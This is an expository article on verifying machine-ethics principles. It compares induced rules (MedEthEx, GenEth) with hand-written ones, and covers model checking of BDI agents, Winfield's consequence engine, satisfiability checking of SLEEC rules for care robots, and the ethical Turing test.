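# Verifying Ethical Principles: Learned Rules Compared with Hand-Written Ones

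## What does it mean to verify an ethical principle?

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build machines whose behaviour respects ethical norms. The machine needs a principle to act on, such as a rule, a ranking of duties, or a learned model of what people permit. People who license the machine or live with it may want better grounds for trusting the principle than a successful demonstration, such as a proof. In computer science, *verification* means showing by mathematics or exhaustive search that a system has some precisely stated property. Engineers verify computer hardware and communication protocols this way. Verifying an ethical principle means showing that a rule about right and wrong, or a machine that acts on one, has such a property.

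How far an ethical principle can be verified depends on its form. Suppose a care robot brings a patient her medicine and she refuses it. The robot can accept the refusal or override it. Overriding it need not involve force, since the robot might call a nurse or urge her to reconsider. The robot could make this choice using any of four kinds of principle.

The designers might encode a *hand-written rule* in a formal language. The rule could be to accept the refusal if the patient is competent and well informed, and otherwise to call a nurse. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) describes an agent of this type. The agent's designers ranked abstract principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", and the agent picks the action whose violations are least serious under that ranking.

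An *induced rule* is also explicit and readable, but a learning algorithm produces it from cases that people have judged. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program built for almost exactly the robot's problem: a competent adult refuses treatment, and a health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Anderson and colleagues gave the program four judged cases. A man refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs (accept). A patient refuses a drug that would only ease some symptoms, because of false rumours about its safety (accept). A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer (try again). A depressed patient refuses simple surgery that could transform his life (try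 again). From these cases the program learned a rule, which they paraphrase roughly as follows: challenge a decision that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would do any harm or would forfeit a large benefit. The Andersons later generalised the method in a system called GenEth.

A *constraint model* is learned from behaviour instead of verdicts. A learning algorithm given records of how experienced nurses handle refusals may infer that hiding a pill in the patient's food is forbidden, since no nurse in the records does it. A *neural moral judge* is a neural network, possibly a language model, that contains no explicit, readable rule and takes in a description of the refusal and outputs a verdict.

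### Three objects of proof, and what proof leaves to people

Suppose the robot runs on an induced rule. A proof might concern the principle itself, for instance that it never ranks accepting above trying again and also trying again above accepting. It might concern the learning algorithm, for instance that every rule it returns agrees with all the cases in its training set. Or it might concern the agent, for instance that the robot accepts whenever the rule favours accepting. None of these implies the others. A robot can follow a contradictory rule faithfully until it reaches a case where the rule contradicts itself, and a robot's software can misapply a good rule. An algorithm can return a rule that agrees with every training case but is bad for the cases nobody judged.

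Part of this division is older than machine ethics. In *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe discussed expert systems, which are programs that give specialist advice from stored rules. They distinguished checking that the stored knowledge is correct from verifying that the program interprets and applies it correctly. With machine learning, the learning algorithm also needs to be checked.

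Any such proof needs a *specification*, a precise statement of the property to be proved. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report by specialists in verification and robotics, describes a common pattern in which the system guarantees some properties on the assumption that others hold. For example, the robot is guaranteed never to override a competent refusal, assuming it judges the patient's competence correctly. If it misjudges the patient's competence, or if the model omits something about the ward, the proof is still valid but doesn't protect the patient.

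A proof also cannot establish that the specification was the right one. That requires *validation*, which means finding out whether the stated property, or the rule itself, is what people wanted. According to Charisi and colleagues, developers verify that the system does what the requirements specify, and validate that the requirements are what the end users want.

Validation mostly consists of asking people. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports interviews in which academic experts assessed each rule for an assistive care robot and then said whether any were missing. They mostly approved, with small changes of wording. But their expertise was in logic, formal verification and software engineering, so their approval is weak evidence of what a patient would want. Another method is the ethical Turing test, described in *A Fuzzy Approach to the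 Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), in which a machine and an ethicist face the same dilemmas and the machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's. A pass shows agreement only on the dilemmas tested, and the test takes the ethicist's answers as the standard.

### Satisfiability checking

A satisfiability checker, or solver, takes a set of conditions and either finds a situation that meets them all or proves that none exists. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to rules that lawyers, ethicists and others write for robots. One of its examples is a robot that helps people dress. One rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes if the user asks and is not underdressed. Another forbids the robot to open them within 40 minutes of the user asking.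 The solver proves that the robot cannot follow both rules when a user who is not underdressed asks for the curtains to be opened.

A solver that checks only whether both rules can hold will find no conflict, because both hold on a day when nobody mentions the curtains. To expose the conflict, the check must also require that a dressed user makes the request. Feng and colleagues call this a *vacuous conflict*, meaning that the situation that triggers the rule appears in no history that obeys the whole set. They also define *situational conflicts*, which arise only in particular circumstances. For example, if the 40-minute ban applied only while a visitor was in the room, the rules could conflict only during a visit.

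Adedeji, Farayola and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health*, met the same difficulty with rules on consent, privacy and fairness for a system that infers mental health from financial records. The solver found that the rules were jointly satisfiable, but its example was a system that collected no data, used no data and recorded no withdrawal of consent. They therefore also gave the solver a violating scenario for each rule, such as collecting data without valid consent, and it proved every one impossible. Because the rules were already among the solver's conditions, any scenario that broke one was bound to be impossible. The test confirms that the formulas capture the intended prohibitions, but does not show whether any actual system obeys them. A further test addressed the worry about emptiness more directly, as the solver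 found that the rules permit data collection when every requirement is met.

### Temporal operators and model checking

Many ethical requirements concern the order of events, which logicians express with *temporal operators*. These operators apply to a run, which is a sequence of states that a system passes through. The table gives the four that matter here. Writers often abbreviate them as G, F, X and U, but Adedeji and colleagues use F for "forbidden".

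| Operator | True of a run when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always p | p holds now and in every later state | always: the robot does not use force |
| eventually p | p holds now or in some later state | eventually: a nurse is present |
| next p | p holds in the very next state | next: the robot waits |
| p until q | q holds now or later, and p holds in every state before that | the robot stays until the nurse arrives |

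*Model checking* decides whether every run of a model has such a property. *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by the method's founders (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009), describes it as an algorithm that takes an abstract model of a design and a formula in temporal logic and determines whether the model satisfies the formula. If it doesn't, the algorithm produces a *counterexample*, a run in which the property fails.

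A model with three states illustrates this. In *Offering*, the robot holds out the medicine. In *Refused*, the patient has said no. In *NurseCalled*, the robot has called a nurse to take over. The patient in this model refuses every time, so *Offering* leads only to *Refused*. From *Refused*, the robot may go back to *Offering* or on to *NurseCalled*, where it stays. The property to check is that whenever the patient has refused, the robot eventually calls a nurse.

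The model has infinitely many runs but only finitely many states, so the checker can search for loops instead of listing every run. A run violates the property if it reaches *Refused* and never reaches *NurseCalled* afterwards, which means it must eventually loop through states other than *NurseCalled*. The checker therefore sets *NurseCalled* aside and looks for a loop among the remaining states. It finds one that alternates between *Refused* and *Offering*. The property fails, and the counterexample is a run in which the robot repeats its offer after every refusal and never calls the nurse.

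The designer can repair this by deleting the arrow from *Refused* back to *Offering*. Every run then goes from the offer to the refusal to the nurse, so the checker proves the property and verification succeeds. Validation still fails, because the robot now calls a nurse about the man who refuses antibiotics on religious grounds, and Anderson and colleagues think a health worker should accept his decision as final.

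Models of real systems are larger but similar. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* includes a case study of Care-O-bot, a domestic assistant robot in a sensor-equipped house at the University of Hertfordshire. Groups of high-level rules define the robot's behaviours, and researchers used model checking to verify properties of its decision-making.

### Two senses of "consistent" and "complete"

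"Verify" and "principle" mean different things in ethical theory and in rule learning, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion about learned principles.

Anderson and colleagues use "consistent" and "complete" in two senses in a single article. They say a good ethical theory is consistent, meaning it never makes one action both right and wrong in the same circumstances, and complete, meaning it tells us how to act in any dilemma we might face. Both requirements apply to all dilemmas. For their learning method, they call a rule complete if it covers all the positive cases and consistent if it covers none of the negative ones, "in relation to all input cases". The input was four judged cases and the same four with the actions swapped.

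The second usage is standard in the method they chose, inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples. A toy problem in *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020), an introduction to the field, shows how much this usage differs from ordinary speech. Alice is happy, but Bob, Claire and Dave are not, and both Alice and Bob build with Lego. The rule "Lego builders are happy" counts as complete because it covers Alice, the only positive example, and as inconsistent because it covers Bob, a negative one. The rule is wrong about Bob, but it doesn't contradict itself. Because real examples contain errors, most systems relax both requirements and look for a rule that covers as many positive and as few negative examples as possible.

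A rule can also fit every training case and still contradict itself elsewhere, as MedEthEx's rule does. The program scores each action from −2 to +2 on three duties: nonmaleficence (preventing harm), beneficence (improving the patient's life) and respect for autonomy. It then subtracts the second action's scores from the first's. The first action is preferable if the differences satisfy any of four clauses.

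| Clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | at least 3 |
| 2 | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
| 3 | at least 1 | any | at least −2 |
| 4 | any | at least 3 | at least −2 |

If two actions score the same on beneficence and autonomy but one is slightly better at preventing harm, the differences are 1, 0, 0. Clause 2 holds, so the more protective action is preferable. If the actions are swapped, the differences become −1, 0, 0 and clause 2 still holds, so the less protective action is preferable as well. Clause 2 alone holds in both directions for 63 of the 729 possible combinations of differences, including the harmless case where the two actions have identical scores.

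None of this happens in the dilemma that MedEthEx was built for. There, accepting and trying again always differ by 2 or 3 on autonomy, and the four clauses select exactly one action in each of the 18 possible cases. But Anderson and colleagues hoped to try the learned principle on other dilemmas involving the same duties, where the contradiction could arise. One reason they gave for choosing logical rules was that a computer can confirm that such rules are consistent across all cases. This check is possible, but running it over all 729 combinations shows that this rule is inconsistent.

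A rule is *consistent and complete relative to the cases* if it covers every rightly judged training case and no wrongly judged one. It is *globally consistent* if it never gives contradictory verdicts in any situation its language can describe, and *total* if it gives some verdict in every such situation. MedEthEx's rule is total, since at least one action comes out preferable at each of the 729 combinations, but it is not globally consistent, because at some combinations both actions do.

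### The checks

A satisfiability checker can test both global consistency and totality. It searches for a situation with contradictory verdicts, or for one with no verdict, and the property holds if the checker proves that there is none. The idea has precedents in medicine. In *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe describe a program that tests whether the rules of ONCOCIN, a cancer-treatment adviser, cover their whole specialised domain, which is completeness in the global sense.

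*Ordering properties* matter when a principle ranks actions. The best known is transitivity, which requires that if A is preferable to B, and B to C, then A is preferable to C. Anderson and colleagues left open whether relations between duties are transitive, but the relation their program learned is not. Suppose three actions are alike on beneficence and autonomy, but the first prevents no harm, the second some harm and the third severe harm. Clause 2 makes the first preferable to the second and the second preferable to the third, but no clause makes the first preferable to the third. This can't happen in the refusal dilemma, which has only two options, but it could for a robot choosing among accepting, persuading and calling a nurse.

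A *named safety property* is a specific bad outcome that someone wants the rules to exclude, or a specific good outcome that the rules must allow. Feng and colleagues call a set of rules *insufficient* if it permits an undesirable behaviour that stakeholders have specified, and *overly restrictive* if it rules out a desirable one. In one of their examples, the robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a user's fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of that call. It must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it cannot stay for the half hour that the stakeholders wanted. The solver can show this only because someone specified the half hour.

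*Agent compliance* means that the machine does what its principle requires. *Formal Raising* (2026) cites work by Dennis and colleagues proving that an autonomous agent selects the most ethical plan available according to a specified policy. A compliant agent will therefore carry out a bad plan if every available plan is bad, and it will follow the policy's ranking of plans even if that ranking is wrong. Compliance is the hardest of these properties to prove when the system learns. Charisi and colleagues point out that formally verifying software that learns requires a symbolic representation of what it has learned. An induced rule is already such a representation, but a neural moral judge does not supply one.

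## What has been proved about hand-written ethical rules?

Hand-written ethical rules are often first written in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them into a formal language before a checker can work on them. One group of researchers, around the computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, takes the ethical rule as given and proves that an agent follows it. Another group, based largely in York and Toronto, checks the rules themselves for contradictions, gaps and other faults.

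### Proving that an agent picks the least bad plan

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues studied machines in which a *beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI) agent* makes the high-level decisions. The agent's beliefs are the statements about the world that the program currently stores as true, and they may be wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. The agent chooses plans by applying explicit rules to its beliefs and goals, which makes its choices much easier to check than the continuous control of motors and wheels.

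The designers give the agent an ethical policy, which it uses to choose among its plans. Suppose the care robot's policy ranks three principles, from most to least serious: do not let the patient come to harm, do not override a competent refusal, and do not disturb the ward. The patient refuses a drug that she badly needs. Leaving would violate the first principle, and hiding the drug in her tea would violate the second. Sounding the nurse's buzzer would wake the ward but violate only the third, so the robot does that. If the buzzer is broken, the robot hides the drug in her tea, because this policy ranks overriding her refusal as less serious than letting her come to harm.

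The property to prove is that the agent never selects a plan when it believes that a better one is available. Logicians often write □ for "always". If B means "the agent believes that" and q ≺ p means "the policy ranks plan q as less bad than plan p", one way to write the property is:

□ ( selected(p) → there is no q such that B available(q) and B (q ≺ p) )

A model checker can test this by checking every choice the agent could face. Dennis and colleagues built an agent with a given ethical policy and proved that it executes the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The B in the formula represents this qualification. A robot can therefore satisfy the property and still drug the tea, either because it wrongly believes the buzzer is broken or because its programmers never thought to give it one.

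### The consequence engine

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) verified a *consequence engine*, a component that predicts the outcomes of a robot's actions. It comes from earlier robot experiments by Alan Winfield's group. Before the robot acts, the engine simulates each available action, scores what would happen to each human and to the robot, and discards all but the ethically best actions.

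In the test scenario, a human is walking towards a hole. The robot could head her off, but would risk a collision, which it would normally avoid. Winfield's group suggested a score of 0 for anyone who stays safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. Three possible actions might then score as follows.

| Action | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on to the goal | 10 (falls) | 0 (safe) |
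| Step into the human's path | 4 (collides) | 4 (collides) |
| Take a short cut across the hole | 10 (falls) | 10 (falls) |

The engine first keeps the actions with the lowest human score, which here leaves only stepping into the human's path. If several actions had survived, the engine would have filtered them by what happens to the robot, and the robot would have taken the one that brought it closest to its goal. When several people are at risk, the engine adds up their scores, so one fall (10) is worse than two collisions (8) but better than three (12). A proof that the engine applies the scores correctly does not show whether they weigh falls against collisions correctly.

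Dennis and colleagues used a model checker called AJPF, which runs the agent's actual program through all its possible executions instead of checking a separate model of it. This avoids one source of error, but AJPF works on Java programs, so they had to rewrite the original Python engine in Java. AJPF also needs a finite number of states, so they replaced the physical arena with a five-by-five grid. The hole is in the middle, and the robot and two humans start along one side. At each step the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

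They proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because sometimes they do: the hole may lie between the robot and a human, so that the robot would fall in before reaching her. They therefore tried a weaker property. Whenever the robot believes that human 1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, it will never afterwards believe that she has fallen:

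□ ( ( B danger(human 1) ∧ B path-to(human 1) ) → □ ¬B fallen(human 1) )

AJPF proved this, and it proved the same property for human 2. (In the published formula, the first "always" covers only the part before the arrow. Read strictly, that version would apply only to runs in which human 1 is in danger from start to finish, which is a far weaker claim.)

It's surprising that both properties hold, because the robot can reach only one human if both walk towards the hole at once. Dennis and colleagues traced the result to an accident of the set-up. The robot always moved first to the same far corner, and whenever both humans were in danger, the hole lay between the robot and human 2. In those cases the robot never believed that it had a path to human 2, so the property about human 2 held because its condition was false. The researchers then exported the program to PRISM, a model checker that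 calculates probabilities, and found that human 1 never falls but human 2 sometimes does.

The proof on the grid implies little about rescues by physical robots. In Winfield's experiments, a robot tried to rescue other small robots that stood in for humans. When one "human" was in danger, the robot diverted it every time. When two were in danger, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The results depended on noise and on which of the two moved first.

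Dennis and colleagues also stated a property about the engine alone, using four possible actions. If the engine selects an action that it believes will let a human fall, it must believe that a human will fall under each of the other three as well. Because this property concerns the engine's choices rather than their outcomes, chance events on the grid or in the humans' movements cannot make it false.

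In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues argue that nobody can show that an agent always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, but it's possible to show that it acts for the right reasons. They gave a robot a separate ethical layer, which simulates the robot's possible behaviours and chooses among them by explicit rules. They believe it was the first robot controller of its kind with formally verified ethical reasoning.

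Bremner and colleagues tested their system with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which they chose because the laws are simple and familiar, not because they thought them a workable ethics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. Many earlier ethical layers could only veto actions that the rest of the robot proposed, which is no help when none of those actions would save anyone. Bremner and colleagues therefore added a planner that can propose rescues. They also added a recorder that logs each decision for later scrutiny.

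Bremner and colleagues tried the robot in physical experiments and then used AJPF to verify that its decision module obeys Asimov's three laws. The proof covers the module's choices given the information it receives, but not the simulation that supplies that information, which relies on assumptions about how the nearby human will behave. The proof also can't make up for gaps in the code being tested. Bremner and colleagues point out that Asimov's laws don't settle what the robot should do when two people are in danger and it can save only one.

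### SLEEC rules

The proofs about agents don't show whether the rules are good. Researchers who work on *SLEEC rules* (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules) start from that question. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users agree on high-level principles such as privacy, relate them to what the machine can do, and then write rules of the form "when this happens, then do that, unless something else is the case". In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) doubt that eliciting values from stakeholders is enough to guarantee a correct system. A checker can at least show whether the resulting rules are consistent with each other.

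The standard example comes from a nursing home. When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it should open them, unless she is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and explains why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, showed how to translate such rules into ordinary logic. The curtain rule becomes three conditionals:

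- If she asks and is dressed, the robot must open the curtains.
- If she asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed, the robot must keep them closed and explain.
- If she asks, is undressed and is highly distressed, the robot must open them.

Exactly one of these applies whenever she asks. This holds for every rule translated this way, because each exception takes over some of the cases from the line before it. The branches of a single rule therefore can't contradict each other at any one moment. Contradictions arise when several rules apply together.

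The translation depends on what "unless" means. Troquard and colleagues take "A unless B" to mean only that A holds if B doesn't. They reject the stronger reading, "A if and only if not B", because someone who says that Ana will attend a meeting unless she is in Rome hasn't said that she'll miss it if she is in Rome. She might join remotely. This is enough for simple exceptions, but chains of exceptions can still be read in different ways. Suppose a robot should open the curtains when asked, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses, unless the smoke alarm is sounding, in which case it calls for help. A dressed user asks it to open the curtains while the alarm is sounding. On Troquard and colleagues' translation, the alarm matters only if the user is also undressed, so the robot must open the curtains. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for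 AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule language in which any true exception displaces the basic response, so the robot no longer has to open them. A property proved for the rule on one reading may therefore be false on the other.

The choice of symbols can also hide a conflict from a consistency test. Troquard and colleagues use one symbol for "must open the curtains" and an unrelated one for "must not open them", so nothing in the logic makes the two exclude each other. If one rule required opening the curtains and another forbade it, the test would find no conflict unless someone added a line stating that the robot can't do both.

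Troquard and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete. Roughly, no known method is fast on every rule set, and in the worst case the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of terms. The rule sets people have written so far are small enough that this doesn't matter much in practice.

### Five faults

Real rules have deadlines, which this translation leaves out. N-Check, a method by Feng and colleagues, handles them. Its software, LEGOS-SLEEC, turns a whole set of timed rules into questions for a satisfiability checker. It looks for the four kinds of fault described earlier and for redundancy, where a rule adds nothing to the others. The table gives the question for each fault and the number of genuine cases the tool found in nine case studies. A history here means a possible sequence of timed events.

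| Fault | The solver searches for | It is a fault if the search | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | a history in which the rule applies and the robot obeys the whole set | fails | 0 |
| Situational conflict | a past that breaks no rule but makes a later breach unavoidable | succeeds | 20 |
| Redundancy | a history that obeys all the other rules but breaks this one | fails | 8 |
| Over-restrictiveness | a history that includes a desirable behaviour and obeys the whole set | fails | 2 |
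| Insufficiency | a history that includes an undesirable behaviour and obeys the whole set | succeeds | 38 |

A redundant rule can start to matter when another rule changes, and people may not notice. Suppose one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes when a dressed user asks. A second requires it to give a signal when she asks, and a third requires it to open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. The first rule adds nothing, but if someone later changes the 20 minutes to 40, the 30-minute limit will matter again. Checking the whole set at once helps find this kind of fault. A tool that compared rules in pairs would miss it here, because neither the second rule nor the third makes the first redundant on its own.

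Situational conflicts are harder to spot, as another pair of curtain rules shows. One requires the robot to open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling for support. The other, which Feng and colleagues made up for this example, forbids the robot to open them for 30 minutes after a dressed user asks. The robot calls for support at minute 1, so it must open the curtains by minute 41. It waits, which breaks no rule. At minute 11 the dressed user asks for the curtains to be opened, so the robot must now keep them closed until minute 41. The ban covers all the time the robot had left to open them, so it will break one of the rules whatever it does.

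If the user had asked one minute earlier, at minute 10, the ban would have ended at minute 40, and the robot could have opened the curtains just before its deadline. The robot could also have avoided the conflict by opening the curtains at minute 5, but it had no way to predict the request. People reading a list of rules are unlikely to notice a problem like this.

This kind of conflict is also hard for solvers to detect. For the other four faults, the solver only has to find one history or prove that there is none, but for a situational conflict it has to find a past for which every possible continuation fails. Because SLEEC deadlines are unbroken periods of time, Feng and colleagues can avoid searching every continuation. The solver instead looks for a period when an action is compulsory that is entirely covered by periods when it is forbidden, as happens between minutes 11 and 41.

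Every situational conflict found in this way has been proved to be real, but the method doesn't find them all, so there may still be some when the tool reports none. For example, a rule might require the robot to call for support, which it can do, but the call would bring into force a second rule that it can't obey. The method can miss this conflict because no single required action is blocked.

### How faulty are hand-written rules?

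Feng and colleagues tested N-Check on nine systems, including an assistive-care robot, a drone that treats diseased trees, a hospital triage system and a monitor for drivers of partly autonomous cars. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules in small teams. Each team met to review its rules by hand and agree on them before the researchers ran the tool. The tool took less than a minute per system on a laptop.

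In all nine systems, it found undesirable behaviours that the rules failed to prevent. Six of the systems had situational conflicts. The driver monitor, with 28 rules, had eight, and the care robot, which was already deployed, had three. Each conflict involved only two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions that the system could measure. None of the systems had vacuous conflicts, probably because people had reviewed the rules by hand, and a rule that nobody can ever follow is easier to notice than one that fails only in unusual circumstances.

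The total number of faults is uncertain. Feng and colleagues' summary gives 62, but their counts by type in the table above add up to 68. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, report 40 for what appears to be the same set of 233 rules. The results also call for caution because the people who wrote the rules were co-authors of the study, although they were kept apart from the tool's developers, and because nine systems are not a representative sample.

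People sometimes also have to judge whether something counts as a fault, particularly for insufficiency. The tool raised 44 insufficiency concerns, and the teams dismissed six because they came from overly general descriptions of bad behaviour. The solver can show that the rules allow patients to disconnect the sensors that track their health, but one team had to discuss whether this was bad.

Even on the lowest count, experts who wrote rules together and reviewed them carefully left dozens of faults. This is the baseline for judging learned principles. Hand-written rules are often wrong, but they have the advantage that a solver can find many of the errors, identify the two or three rules responsible and produce an example of a situation in which they go wrong. The teams repaired most of the faults in the same sessions, usually by adding a rule (60% of changes) or refining one (23%).

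### Repairing rules and checking robots against them

A repair can remove a fault and still make the rules worse. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a home-care robot, whose tasks they chose with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within 2 minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call within 4 minutes of finding the user on the floor, if she assents. If she does not assent, it must make no call for 4 minutes.

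Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1. The robot must call by minute 3 and must not call before minute 4. Calinescu and colleagues suggest resolving the conflict by cutting the ban to 1 minute. The robot can then respect the ban and still call in time, even if the alarm sounds at the moment she falls. But the shorter ban also applies when there is no fire, so a conscious user who falls and refuses help has only a minute before the rules allow the robot to call anyway. An exception for smoke alarms would have resolved the conflict without weakening her right to refuse. A solver that checks only for conflicts would accept either repair.

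The same rule is also over-restrictive. An unconscious person can't assent, so the robot must not call for help during the first 4 minutes, when she may need it most. Calinescu and colleagues changed the exception so that it applies only if the user is responsive. To determine whether she is, they suggest that the robot ask "Are you okay?" and use a neural network to interpret her reaction. The repaired rule is logically better, but it depends on a perception system that the solver doesn't model.

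Once the rules are in order, SLEEC-TK can check whether a robot's design follows them. The design is written in RoboChart, a language for robots whose diagrams have a precise mathematical meaning. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which the engineers have mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The checker produces a run that breaks the original fall rule. In this run, the robot tells the user that it's time to eat and goes to fetch the ingredients, and then she falls. Three minutes pass before the robot abandons the ingredients, and two more before it confirms that she assents and calls for help. The call therefore comes five minutes after the fall, one minute later than the rule allows.

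A successful check would have proved that the design follows the rules. Other tools can then generate code from the design automatically, which reduces the risk of new programming mistakes. The proof still depends on the robot detecting the fall when it happens and interpreting the user's answer correctly. Calinescu and colleagues' process also includes guardrails that block forbidden actions while the robot runs, and a language model that helps people understand and debug the rules.

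Other recent work aims to make the checks easier to use. Kolyakov and colleagues' new version of LEGOS-SLEEC checks for the same five faults but hides irrelevant details when explaining a fault. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer each tried both versions, and all four resolved problems faster with the new one. But they worked on different problems with each version, and some of the gain came from an auto-complete feature. The study shows that explanations can be made clearer, but it doesn't extend what the tool can prove.

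Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, start from the values behind the rules. People describe values such as autonomy as goals, alongside the system's ordinary goals, and software translates the goals into SLEEC rules for LEGOS-SLEEC to check. They applied this method to a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health, and the tool found a situational conflict. If the patient restricts her consent while the system is tracking her outdoors, one rule requires the tracking to continue and another forbids it.

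The check covers the translated rules but not the translation from values to formulas, which can also introduce errors. One goal in this case study, as stated in English, is to monitor only the vital signs that the patient has authorised. Its formula forbids unauthorised monitoring only when her consent status is "full", so on its own it would allow the system to monitor signs she hasn't authorised once she reduces her consent to "partial". Another goal might cover that case, but a formula like this can pass all five checks without having the same meaning as the English sentence beside it.

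## What can be checked about ethical rules induced from cases?

A solver can check an explicit rule whether a person or a learning algorithm wrote it. Unlike a hand-written rule, an induced rule also comes with a guarantee from the algorithm that it agrees with a set of judged cases. The guarantee doesn't cover situations nobody judged. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), which describes the successor to MedEthEx, allows a good test of how an induced rule handles those situations, because it gives a learned principle in full along with the six cases behind it.

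### How GenEth learns a principle

The principle is for a car that can take over from its driver, who may be speeding, drifting out of the lane or about to hit something. The car must either take control or leave the driver alone. It has five duties: prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. Each action gets a whole number for each duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it.

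A case is the difference between two actions' scores. Suppose the driver has been weaving in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores 1 on lane-keeping and −1 on autonomy. Leaving the driver alone scores −1 and 1. The two actions score the same on everything else. The ethicist judges that the car should take control, so GenEth subtracts the second action's scores from the first's and records the result, +2 on lane-keeping and −2 on autonomy, as a *positive case*. It also records the reverse, −2 and +2, as a *negative case*, because the principle must not favour leaving the driver alone here.

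As in MedEthEx, a principle is a list of clauses that set minimums for these differences, and meeting any one clause makes the first action preferable. GenEth finds the minimums in four steps:

1. Start with one clause whose minimums are as low as possible, so that it covers every case, positive and negative.
2. Raise the minimums until the clause covers no negative case.
3. If some positive cases are now uncovered, add a new clause with the lowest possible minimums, and raise them until it covers no negative case but at least one of the remaining positive ones.
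4. Repeat step 3 until the clauses cover every positive case.

In the Andersons' first case, an object is ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane, so the car should not intervene. The two actions differ only on autonomy, by 2, so GenEth needs to raise only one minimum. The resulting principle is that an action is preferable if it is no more than one degree worse on autonomy.

The second case is the weaving driver, and this principle gives the wrong answer because taking control is two degrees worse on autonomy, which makes leaving the driver alone preferable under the clause. GenEth starts again from the lowest minimums and this time also has to raise the minimum on lane-keeping to −1. That excludes the new negative case but doesn't cover the new positive one, so GenEth adds a second clause, under which an action is preferable if it is at least one degree better on lane-keeping.

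New cases can also change how GenEth describes situations. The third case, a driver speeding to a hospital with a passenger, adds the duties about speed and imminent harm. The fourth requires wider scales for harm and collisions. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, the program asks the user to change a verdict, add a feature or use a finer scale. *GENETH*, an earlier paper on the system by Anderson and Anderson, gives an example about reminding patients to take medicine. The system should notify someone when a patient doesn't respond at all, but not when a patient doesn't want to take the medicine yet. The two cases had the same scores until the user added a duty to maximise interaction with the patient.

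### What the algorithm guarantees

GenEth's principle covers every positive training case and no negative one, so it is complete and consistent relative to those cases. Because its clauses contain only minimums, improving an action on any duty can never make that action stop being preferable, even in situations outside the training set.

This second guarantee limits which judgements the program can learn. Suppose an ethicist says that the car should take control when doing so gains one degree of lane-keeping and loses two degrees of autonomy, but not when it gains the same and loses only one. No list of minimums fits both verdicts, because any clause that covers the first situation also covers the second. The guarantee about training cases therefore holds only if a list of minimums can fit all the ethicist's verdicts.

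A principle can agree with every case it was learned from and still give terrible verdicts on other cases. After four cases, GenEth had learned a principle with three clauses. An action was preferable if it was at least one degree better on lane-keeping, or at least one degree better on preventing collisions, or worse by no more than one degree on lane-keeping, one on autonomy and three on preventing imminent harm. This principle agreed with all four cases.

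Suppose a person is in front of the car, and the driver can't change lanes and hasn't begun to brake. Taking control is two degrees worse on autonomy and two degrees better on preventing harm. None of the three clauses favours taking control, and the third favours leaving the driver alone, so the car would let the driver hit the person. The Andersons don't remark on this, but their sixth case is this situation, and adding it corrects the principle. The guarantee would still have been true if they had stopped at four cases and kept the uncorrected principle.

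### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson devised the ethical Turing test, described earlier, to evaluate GenEth's principles. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions covering four domains: reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering a refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%, and there was no question on which a majority disagreed with it.

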